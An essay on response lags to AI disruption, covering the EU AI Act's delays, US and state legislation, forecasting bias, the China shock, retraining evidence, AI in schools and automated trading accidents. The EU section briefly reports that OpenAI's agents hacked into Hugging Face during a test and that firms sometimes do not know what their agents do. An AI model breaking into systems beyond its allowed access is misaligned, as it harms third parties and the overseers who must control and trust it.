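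A handful of well-known emergencies is too few to separate the effects of these features reliably. The comparison within the CARES Act is the most informative because the law, the month and the crisis were the same. It suggests that if AI caused mass layoffs, a government could send everyone a flat payment within weeks of deciding to, while individual assessments or retraining would take much longer. The decision might come late, because layoffs spread over thousands of firms would produce no single event like Lehman's failure to prompt it.

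### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it in June 2024. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it, so lawmakers had to add such rules during the negotiations.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the Commission could not investigate those developers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties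 began.

Those powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

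The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents on 6 November, more than three months after OpenAI's disclosure. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission asked because it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report cannot remove the recognition lag if the company has not noticed the incident.

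The Act's most extensive duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as software for recruiting staff, assessing credit or deciding who gets public benefits. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The response time, counted from the Commission's proposal, is now more than six and a half years, and more than seven for AI built into regulated products.

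In the preamble to that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards, which firms need in order to know how to comply, and in setting up national authorities. Member states were supposed to name those authorities by August 2025, but only nine of the 27 had fully done so by June 2026, according to Forkast, a news site that is not the strongest source for such a count.

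The EU enacted this postponement in just over eight months, compared with 39 months for the original Act, partly because the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission skipped this step because it considered the changes technical. Industry groups mostly welcomed the extra time, which the Commission estimated would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Consumer and civil-society groups objected.

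The postponement also lets some high-risk systems avoid the duties even after they begin. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market at that point is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A recruitment tool that goes on sale during the extra 16 months can therefore remain exempt until its maker significantly changes the design.

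The same amending law contains the EU's fastest AI rule so far. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban was not among the main changes the Commission proposed in November 2025. Lawmakers added it after a public outcry early in 2026 over images made with the chatbot Grok, and it began to apply on 2 December. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm was easy to see, hardly anyone defended it, and a ban needs fewer technical standards than a rule on building fair recruitment tools.

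### The United States

In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing sexual deepfakes, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law on the safety of the most capable models. *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* found no consensus in December on which ideas could become law.

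The main dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have blocked state rules for three years. That draft became the FRONTIER Act. Democrat Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, and that some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

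Quick drafting can leave gaps in a bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow down or stop a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents inside structured tests and covers only systems offered to other people. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

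The executive branch has preferred voluntary measures. President Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a framework for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A bill introduced in November would make such reviews compulsory, but a company could release its model if the government missed its own deadline. The public would then bear the risk of a slow or understaffed review.

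On 29 September the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The government reached the accord about ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. That looks quick compared with the other AI cases, but only because the government accepted promises that nobody can enforce in court, so whether the accord reduces any harm depends on what the companies do.

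The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

States have acted sooner. In 2024, Illinois passed a law that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. It took effect on 1 January 2026, about 17 months after the governor signed it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

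### Britain and Australia

Britain's government knows an unusual amount about frontier models. In 2023 it founded the first state institute for testing them, and in July 2024 it said it would seek to pass a law regulating their developers. Its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

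The breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, began in June 2026. Notification followed in September and a hearing in October. The dates don't show whether the people responsible for the portal failed to notice the breach for three months or noticed it and were slow to disclose it. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a stricter disclosure deadline in the second.

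### Why the responses were late

Officials can respond late because they did not know about a problem, could not act on it, or chose not to. Better information shortens the delay only in the first case, and more staff or authority only in the second. The last column of the table gives a judgment about which reason explains most of each delay, and several of these judgments are debatable. For the vaccine, the dates cover only the final authorisation.

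| Case | Problem began | Recognised | Decision | Remedy took effect | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Aug 2007 | Sept 2008 | 3 Oct 2008 | 28 Oct 2008 | Did not know |
| Dodd-Frank rules | Aug 2007 | Sept 2008 | July 2010 | Under two-thirds of rules by July 2015 | Could not act faster |
| US Covid payments of $1,200 | March 2020 | March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | Mid-April 2020 | Little delay |
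| US Covid benefits for the self-employed | March 2020 | March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | First payments in early May 2020 in the average state | Could not act faster |
| US Covid vaccine | 9 Nov 2020 (results) | 20 Nov 2020 (application) | 11 Dec 2020 | 14 Dec 2020 | Chose to check the data |
| Ozone | 1930s | 1974 | Sept 1987 | 1989; production in rich countries ended by 1996 | Did not know, then chose to wait |
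| EU duties for high-risk AI | No clear date | April 2021 | June 2024 | Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | Could not act, partly by choice |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2022 | 2022 | June 2024 | Duties Aug 2025, enforcement Aug 2026 | Chose to phase in |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | No clear date | Early 2026 | July 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | Little delay |
| US federal law on frontier AI | No clear date | By July 2026 | None by early Dec 2026 | None | Chose not to act, or could not agree |
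| White House accord | No clear date | By July 2026 | 29 Sept 2026 | Voluntary | Chose not to bind companies |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | No clear date | By 2024 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2026 | Chose to give notice |
| New York RAISE Act | No clear date | By June 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | Chose to give notice |
| UK frontier AI bill | No clear date | By July 2024 | None listed in Sept 2026 | None | Chose not to act |
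| Medicare portal breach | June 2026 | Sept 2026 (notification) | Hearing in Oct 2026 | No date | Unclear |

The best-known warning about AI policy is that policymakers know too little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly, concluded in July that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act on it. This is Collingridge's information problem with less time to act. The panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Dozens of instruments for governing AI are in use, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

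This explanation is probably right for most of the world. A health ministry with no one who can test a model has to rely on what the developer reports. Even the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes a full report only once a year, with shorter briefs in between, and is preparing its next report for a meeting in May 2027. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete, as measured by METR, keeps doubling every four months, it will by then be more than five times what it was when the first report appeared.

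Lack of knowledge explains less of the delay in the governments with the most influence over AI, where the causes are mainly political. American legislators have held hearings and read the incident reports, and in an AP-NORC poll that WPXI cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Congress has not agreed on who should regulate AI, and the president has said he prefers companies to police themselves. Britain has the experts but has not written its AI bill. More evidence might still change some minds in both countries, as the discovery of the ozone hole did.

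The EU's high-risk duties are harder to classify. The EU could hardly have enforced them in August 2026 without standards and national authorities. But governments had two years to name an authority, which required appointing an office and paying for it, and most did not. The EU's inability to act therefore seems to be at least partly the result of earlier choices. The same applies to the unemployment offices of 2020, whose states had put off replacing old software for years.

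These AI cases also cover only part of society's ability to cope with AGI. Most of the laws regulate how developers build AI and how people use it, and none would add a caseworker to a benefit office or a place at a college. A country could enforce all of them on time and still face the queue in the invented case. The unemployment payments of 2020 are better evidence about that kind of harm than the AI Act. They suggest that even if a law passes in two weeks, the first payments would arrive one or two months later, and the last much later than that.

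### The case for slow procedure

Many lawyers and civil-liberties groups would object to treating all this time as waste. Consultation lets people affected by a rule point out its flaws. Impact assessments force officials to compare alternatives, and courts protect minorities that a frightened majority might ignore. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used one of its sections to secretly collect the phone records of most Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme that year, nearly 14 years after passing the law.

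Haste can also cost money. Applicants for the emergency benefits of 2020 could at first certify their own eligibility. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits was lost to fraud. Rushing may not save time either. In 2011 a court struck down one of the first rules issued under the Dodd-Frank Act because the regulator had not properly assessed its economic effects.

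These are good reasons to keep some procedures slow, but they justify only the time spent deliberating. Negotiators spent much of the AI Act's first three years arguing over which uses to ban and how to treat police surveillance, and the law is probably better for it. Waiting for a member state to name an authority or for a committee to finish a technical standard does not make anyone's rights safer. Here the delay also weakens rights, because the postponed duties were meant to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, credit and benefits. The EU's quickest step was to postpone those duties, and the Commission did so without an impact assessment.

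Careful procedure also depends on the situation staying roughly the same while people deliberate. It nearly did while Congress wrote Dodd-Frank, because the banks had already collapsed or been rescued and were in no condition to take the same risks again soon. The situation is much less stable when a harm doubles every few months, or when every system sold before the deadline can remain exempt.

A government can try to get the benefits of both by acting first and reviewing later. The EU is doing this with its ban on sexual deepfake systems, which already applies while the Commission takes comments on its guidelines until January 2027. The Montreal Protocol did it successfully, and anyone could check the ozone measurements. The Patriot Act also had such a safeguard, because its section on records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it. Most of the public and many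 legislators did not know how the government was using that section until a leak in 2013. Acting first is therefore much safer when outsiders can see the effects and the measure is easy to withdraw. Extra caseworkers and temporary payments meet both conditions fairly well, while new surveillance powers usually meet neither.

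## Can people adjust their work, skills and habits as fast as AI changes them?

Laws, payments and extra caseworkers are only part of an adjustment. People also have to notice that their situation is changing, and many then have to find other work, learn new skills or give up old habits. Evidence from earlier shocks suggests this can take much longer than passing a law.

### Judging fast growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps multiplying by the same factor. In the classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a few yearly figures and asked for an intuitive guess at a later one. In one such series, the figures are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the correct figure five years later is 22,026. About 90% of the participants guessed less than half of the correct value. According to *Inverse statistics and misperception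 of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), most people applied only about a fifth of the true exponent when they saw numbers, and a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. Someone who applied a fifth of the exponent to the series above, and made no other adjustment, would guess about 400.

Schonger and Sele ran a similar test for *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). They surveyed 459 students in Switzerland on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's shops and universities were closed. The students read about a country with 974 infections and agreed not to use calculators. A randomly chosen group was told that infections were growing by 26% a day and guessed the number after 30 days. The median guess was 15,000, while the correct answer is about a million, and 90% of the group guessed too low. The group also guessed how many infections the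 country could avoid by cutting the daily growth rate to 9%. The median guess was 8,600, and the correct answer is about 986,000.

The students did better when the same facts were presented differently. A second group, told that infections doubled every three days, gave a median estimate of 256,000. Students asked how long the country would take to reach a million infections gave a median of 30 days, which is correct. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, found that predictions were also close to the target when people saw the data on a logarithmic scale. So the bias seems to depend a good deal on presentation, and METR's habit of quoting doubling times probably helps.

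Correcting the bias can also change which policies people support. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the spread of the virus over the next 15 days. Those who estimated it in three-day steps gave figures 173% higher than those who made a single 15-day estimate, and they were more willing to support a lockdown. The study measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether anyone later behaved differently.

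A finance ministry's experts may underestimate AI progress even though they can use spreadsheets instead of relying on intuition. In 2022, 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) took part in a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low odds to the scores that AI later achieved on three other tests.

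Later panels made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The surprise was smaller than it looks, since a score of 33% meant five problems out of 15 and, as a commenter pointed out, earlier models had already solved three between them. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected a model to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* recounts that before the survey ended, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

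These forecasters understood exponential growth, so their mistake was probably doubting that the trend would continue. Such doubts are often right. For example, the 2022 forecasters' median predictions for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were at least 32 times what the machines captured in 2024. But across all settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. A government planning for AI could reasonably start from the trend and ask its experts to justify any departure from it.

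### When factory jobs went to China

Even with a perfect forecast, people still need time to change how they earn a living. The best-studied modern example is the *China shock*, the surge in American imports from China that began in the 1990s and sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose factories competed with Chinese goods with those whose factories did not. Because American demand can raise both imports and employment, they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition. In work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that this competition reduced American employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

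The surge in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment rates and incomes in the affected places were still depressed in 2019. Employment there would have recovered within a few years if people had moved quickly into other work. About 86% of the fall in manufacturing employment showed up as a fall in total employment, so other industries offset only about a seventh of it.

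In 2025 they and two co-authors published another study, which followed individual workers. The number of jobs in the affected places had more than recovered, but mainly because young adults and immigrants had taken their first American jobs there, often low-paid ones in health care, shops and restaurants. Hardly any of the recovery came from former factory workers changing industry. Most stayed where they were, and on average they never fully made up their lost earnings.

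Comparing places in this way shows which ones fell behind, but not how the country as a whole fared. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2019 that places with many graduates gained service jobs while others lost factory jobs. The gains went largely to different people in different towns, so they are weak evidence that individuals can adjust quickly.

Some native-born adults under 40 and many immigrants moved, but older people mostly stayed. Moving is hard for a family that owns a house in a declining town, because it has to sell the house cheaply, buy or rent somewhere more expensive, and leave behind relatives who look after the children. And by the 2000s, people without degrees could no longer get the large pay rise that moving to a big city had once brought.

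Retraining can be a poor investment too. Suppose a course costs a worker $60,000 in fees and lost wages, then raises her pay by $6,000 a year. She needs ten years to recover the cost, so the course makes financial sense at 30, but not at 58 if she plans to retire at 65. If AI is likely to automate the new job within five years, it doesn't make sense at 30 either. Rapid change therefore weakens the incentive to retrain while increasing the number of people who need to.

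The China shock is an imperfect guide to how people would adjust to AI. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that it did the most harm in places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries. Much of the work that AI can do is instead in large cities, where people have degrees and a choice of employers, which should help them adjust. But the China shock removed less than 2% of American jobs over twelve years and did not affect most other industries. If AI affected many kinds of office work at once, people would have fewer unaffected industries to move into.

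### Sixty years of slow wages

The China shock hurt particular places, but wages can also lag behind output per worker across a whole country. The economic historian Robert Allen called the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. By the estimates Allen used in 2009, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

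Wages eventually more than caught up, but a weaver who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by 1840. Many British workers moved from villages to industrial towns, but this did not end the pause in wage growth. In Allen's account, the new machinery made capital scarce and therefore profitable, so the gains went to its owners. Wages began to keep pace only once the owners had reinvested enough of their profits to give most workers modern equipment.

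Historians reconstruct prices and wages from patchy sources, so the figures are open to dispute, and Gregory Clark's series shows wages growing faster. Allen's mechanism also may not apply to AI. But his result shows that a country can grow richer for two generations while most of its workers get little of the gain.

### Does retraining work?

Governments usually respond to job losses by offering training, and the evidence on whether it works is mixed. The US Labor Department ran a randomised trial of its main programmes for jobseekers, with more than 30,000 people in 28 areas. After 30 months, people who could get both career counselling and money for training earned no more than people who could get counselling alone. However, many people in the counselling-only group found training elsewhere, so the trial is a weak test of training itself.

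Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, which pays for training and longer unemployment benefits when imports destroy jobs. Officials decided which groups of workers qualified, and some officials were more lenient than others. Groups were assigned to officials largely by chance, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not receive help. Over ten years, those who received it earned about $50,000 more in total. By the end of that period, they no longer earned more per year than the others, perhaps because their new skills had lost value.

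The best results come from *sectoral programmes*, which train people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed four randomised trials and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training. But these programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, turn many away, and take in hundreds or a few thousand people. Nobody has shown that they would work for a million people at once, and local employers have a limited number of vacancies.

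Good training also takes time to work. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber analysed more than 200 studies of employment programmes in 2018 and found average effects near zero in the first year, with larger gains after two or three. Training is therefore a reasonable response to a change that takes ten years, but a poor one in the first two years of a sudden change, when people mostly need money.

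Some employers try to train people to cope with change itself. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) are hopeful about this in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, but the effects they cite are small. A meta-analysis of workplace resilience courses found an improvement of about 0.25 standard deviations soon afterwards, but only 0.07 at a later follow-up.

### Young workers and AI

Evidence about AI itself is newer and harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". In the first version of the study, a year earlier, they found no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

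The 2025 version compared occupations within the same firm, which rules out the explanation that firms with many programmers or customer-service agents were doing badly. It cannot rule out other causes that affected the same occupations at about the time ChatGPT appeared, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of technology companies' pandemic hiring spree. The 19% is also a relative gap, so it does not mean that firms dismissed a fifth of their young staff. They could have produced most of the gap by hiring fewer beginners.

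Remote work may also be reducing the hiring of beginners in jobs that AI can do. Those jobs are mostly done at a computer, and people can often do them from home. Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so a firm with a scattered staff may prefer to hire experienced people. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found evidence of the effect on learning. Software engineers who sat near their teammates received roughly a fifth more feedback on their code, and junior engineers benefited most.

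Remote work fits the timing less well. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2019, and 15% again in 2023, after three years of widespread remote work. The share then fell to 7%. This suggests remote work is not the whole explanation, unless its effect took years to appear, but it does not show how much of the fall came from AI and how much from the end of the hiring spree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found in 2025 that their result did not come only from jobs that people can do from home.

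Wu, by contrast, found no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in their job prospects, but much weaker evidence against the ADP result, because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. It leaves out a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a café, and one who stays on for a master's degree.

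A rough calculation shows that both findings could be true. If a fifth of young graduates used to go into the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall there would affect nearly 4% of all young graduates. If three-quarters of those found other work or went on studying, unemployment among young graduates would rise by about one percentage point. This could easily pass for an ordinary fluctuation. (The one-fifth and the three-quarters are assumptions, not measurements.)

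Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not gives better evidence of whether AI is the cause. In 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared about 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting generative AI reduced junior staff relative to those that did not, mainly by hiring fewer. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Overall, the evidence makes it fairly likely that beginners are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible main cause, though nobody has yet shown this conclusively.

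### AI-written essays

Schools and universities are a useful test of how quickly habits change, because ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gave nearly all of them the same problem at once. Students could now get a passable essay in seconds. Teachers noticed within weeks, so the recognition lag was very short. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in early January 2023, then dropped the ban in May, when the schools chancellor called it a "knee-jerk" reaction.

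Students also changed quickly. In Higher Education Policy Institute surveys of about a thousand British undergraduates each, the share who had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in the 2024 survey to 88% a year later. Students mostly used it for help such as explaining ideas or summarising articles, and 18% of students had put AI-written text directly into their work. Only 36% said their university had helped them develop AI skills.

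Many institutions first tried software meant to detect AI writing. Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism, released a detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University switched it off that August, after calculating that even at the 1% error rate Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the papers the university submitted the year before. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers and found that the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average.

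Human markers did no better. In 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers written by AI to real take-home exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers missed 94% of the AI answers and on average gave them higher grades than real students' answers.

That left universities with the slower remedy of changing their assessments. Australia's regulator asked every university for a plan by mid-2024. In 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into supervised ones and open ones in which students may use AI. Some teachers had immediately returned to supervised exams with pen and paper, but others held off because a three-hour exam cannot teach or test the skills that go into a long essay.

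The delay probably mattered for learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with their maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers avoided most of this harm. Students could start using the ordinary chatbot in an evening, but somebody had to design the better version and teachers had to learn to use it.

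### "People have always adapted"

For the most part, people adapted to looms, electricity and computers and ended up better off, usually after somebody had predicted disaster. People can also learn to use AI itself quickly. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which those with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Expert opinion is divided on how resilient people will be to the changes AI will bring. The Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed 386 experts in 2026 for *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*. Of these, 45% expected people to be little or not at all resilient, and about half expected them to be at least somewhat resilient.

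But "people adapted" can mean that the same people found new work, or that their children did. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, who were mostly young women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Young women who entered the job market afterwards were just as likely to have work as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring. Ten years later, though, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women to have a lower-paid occupation or no job at all.

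The same thing happened after the China shock, when the affected places recovered largely through people who had been too young to work when it hit. A society can adjust this way without many individuals changing course, but it takes decades, and the workers who lose their jobs bear much of the harm. It also depends on new workers being able to find entry-level jobs. If AI is causing the 19% gap, it is closing some of those jobs to the age group that did most of the adjusting in earlier cases. People of that age do have about forty years to benefit from a new skill, as long as employers still want it by the time they have learned it.

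## What happens when decisions are needed faster than people can make them?

When people cannot learn or decide fast enough, an institution can hand its decisions to AI. The government of the invented country could end its queue this way, because a reliable system could decide all 550,000 benefit claims a month. But caseworkers who only watch a system decide claims may forget how to decide them. After a few years they might be unable to tell whether a refusal was wrong, or to take over if the government had to switch the system off.

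An institution that keeps people involved in every decision may act too late, while one that delegates decisions to AI may lose the ability to judge or reverse what the AI does. This choice is harder when decisions must be made faster. Someone can take a day to read a benefit claim, but trades on a stock exchange may have to go through in less than a second, too quickly for anyone to check each one first.

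### Why competitors delegate

Suppose two insurers have people approve every large policy, which takes two days. Managers at both firms would like to keep this check because experienced staff sometimes catch expensive mistakes. But if one firm lets its AI approve policies in seconds, it wins customers from the other, which soon does the same. Both firms then have about the same share of customers as before but no people checking the policies, even though each AI did what its firm wanted. An honest AI could warn the managers about losing their experienced staff, but it would also have to tell them that keeping the two-day check meant losing business.

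*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that states face similar pressure from rivals in defence and economic planning. It adds that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so some skills could become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them.

A rule that binds every competitor can remove this pressure. Airlines compete fiercely on cost, but they all put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet because regulators require it. No regulator can impose such a rule on rival armies, and even where one can, the rule can take a long time to arrive. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) notes that industrialists in the age of steam argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, and that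 deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

### Two accidents in automated trading

Software has made many of the fastest decisions in financial markets for years, and there are detailed records of what went wrong. On 6 May 2010, share prices in the United States were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates futures trading.

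The firm used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). The weakness of this rule is that the program sells faster when frightened traders push up volume, even if hardly anyone wants to buy.

Buyers were already withdrawing from the market for E-Minis on May 6, 2010. Their offers shrank from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 some four minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Berman, 2010). The price of E-Minis fell by 5% in five minutes. The Dow Jones share index lost 573 points between 2:42 and 2:47, according to SEC testimony, and was then 9.16% below the previous day's close.

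The official findings, reprinted by the AI Incident Database as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, report more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some individual shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Prices recovered quickly, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

Berman reports that many of the people in charge of the trading programs switched them off or traded less because they could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was faulty. When Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, only about $25 million of buying would have absorbed the sales at that price. Nobody was confident enough to buy, and a minute later the shares were down 36%. They then rose by more than 25% in five minutes.

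The crash did not require a malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market's trading records, found that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, did not cause it and traded much as they had over the previous three days. Berman agrees that they did not start the wave of selling, but found that they sold as prices fell. The selling program also followed its instructions, though these would have been better with a minimum price. The crash is therefore a fairly good precedent for a harmful side-effect.

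Regulators took much longer to explain the crash than the market took to recover from it. After 12 days they published a preliminary report that contained facts but no explanation. They published their final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash (CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Berman's team needed three months to combine the stock exchanges' records because each exchange kept them in its own format.

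The second accident was an ordinary software failure at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician updating the firm's trading software in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had not used since 2003, and the code could no longer detect when it had filled an order. On 1 August, a new type of order activated the old code. While handling 212 small customer orders, the software made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

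Staff at Knight Capital had several chances to stop its trading error. Knight's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as trading began, but their screen didn't show the limits on each account, sounded no alarm and could not stop the orders. While they searched for the cause, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began malfunctioning in the same way. The loss brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports.

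Knight recognised within minutes that something was wrong, but its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the software was still trading. An automatic limit on the firm's losses or positions would have stopped all orders without a diagnosis. Knight already had such a limit for some of one trading group's strategies.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule, set in advance, that stops trading when prices move too far too fast. The exchange's software compares the current price with a reference price, and if the difference passes a threshold, it stops matching buyers with sellers for a fixed time. During the pause, people can check their data, cancel orders and decide whether to resume trading.

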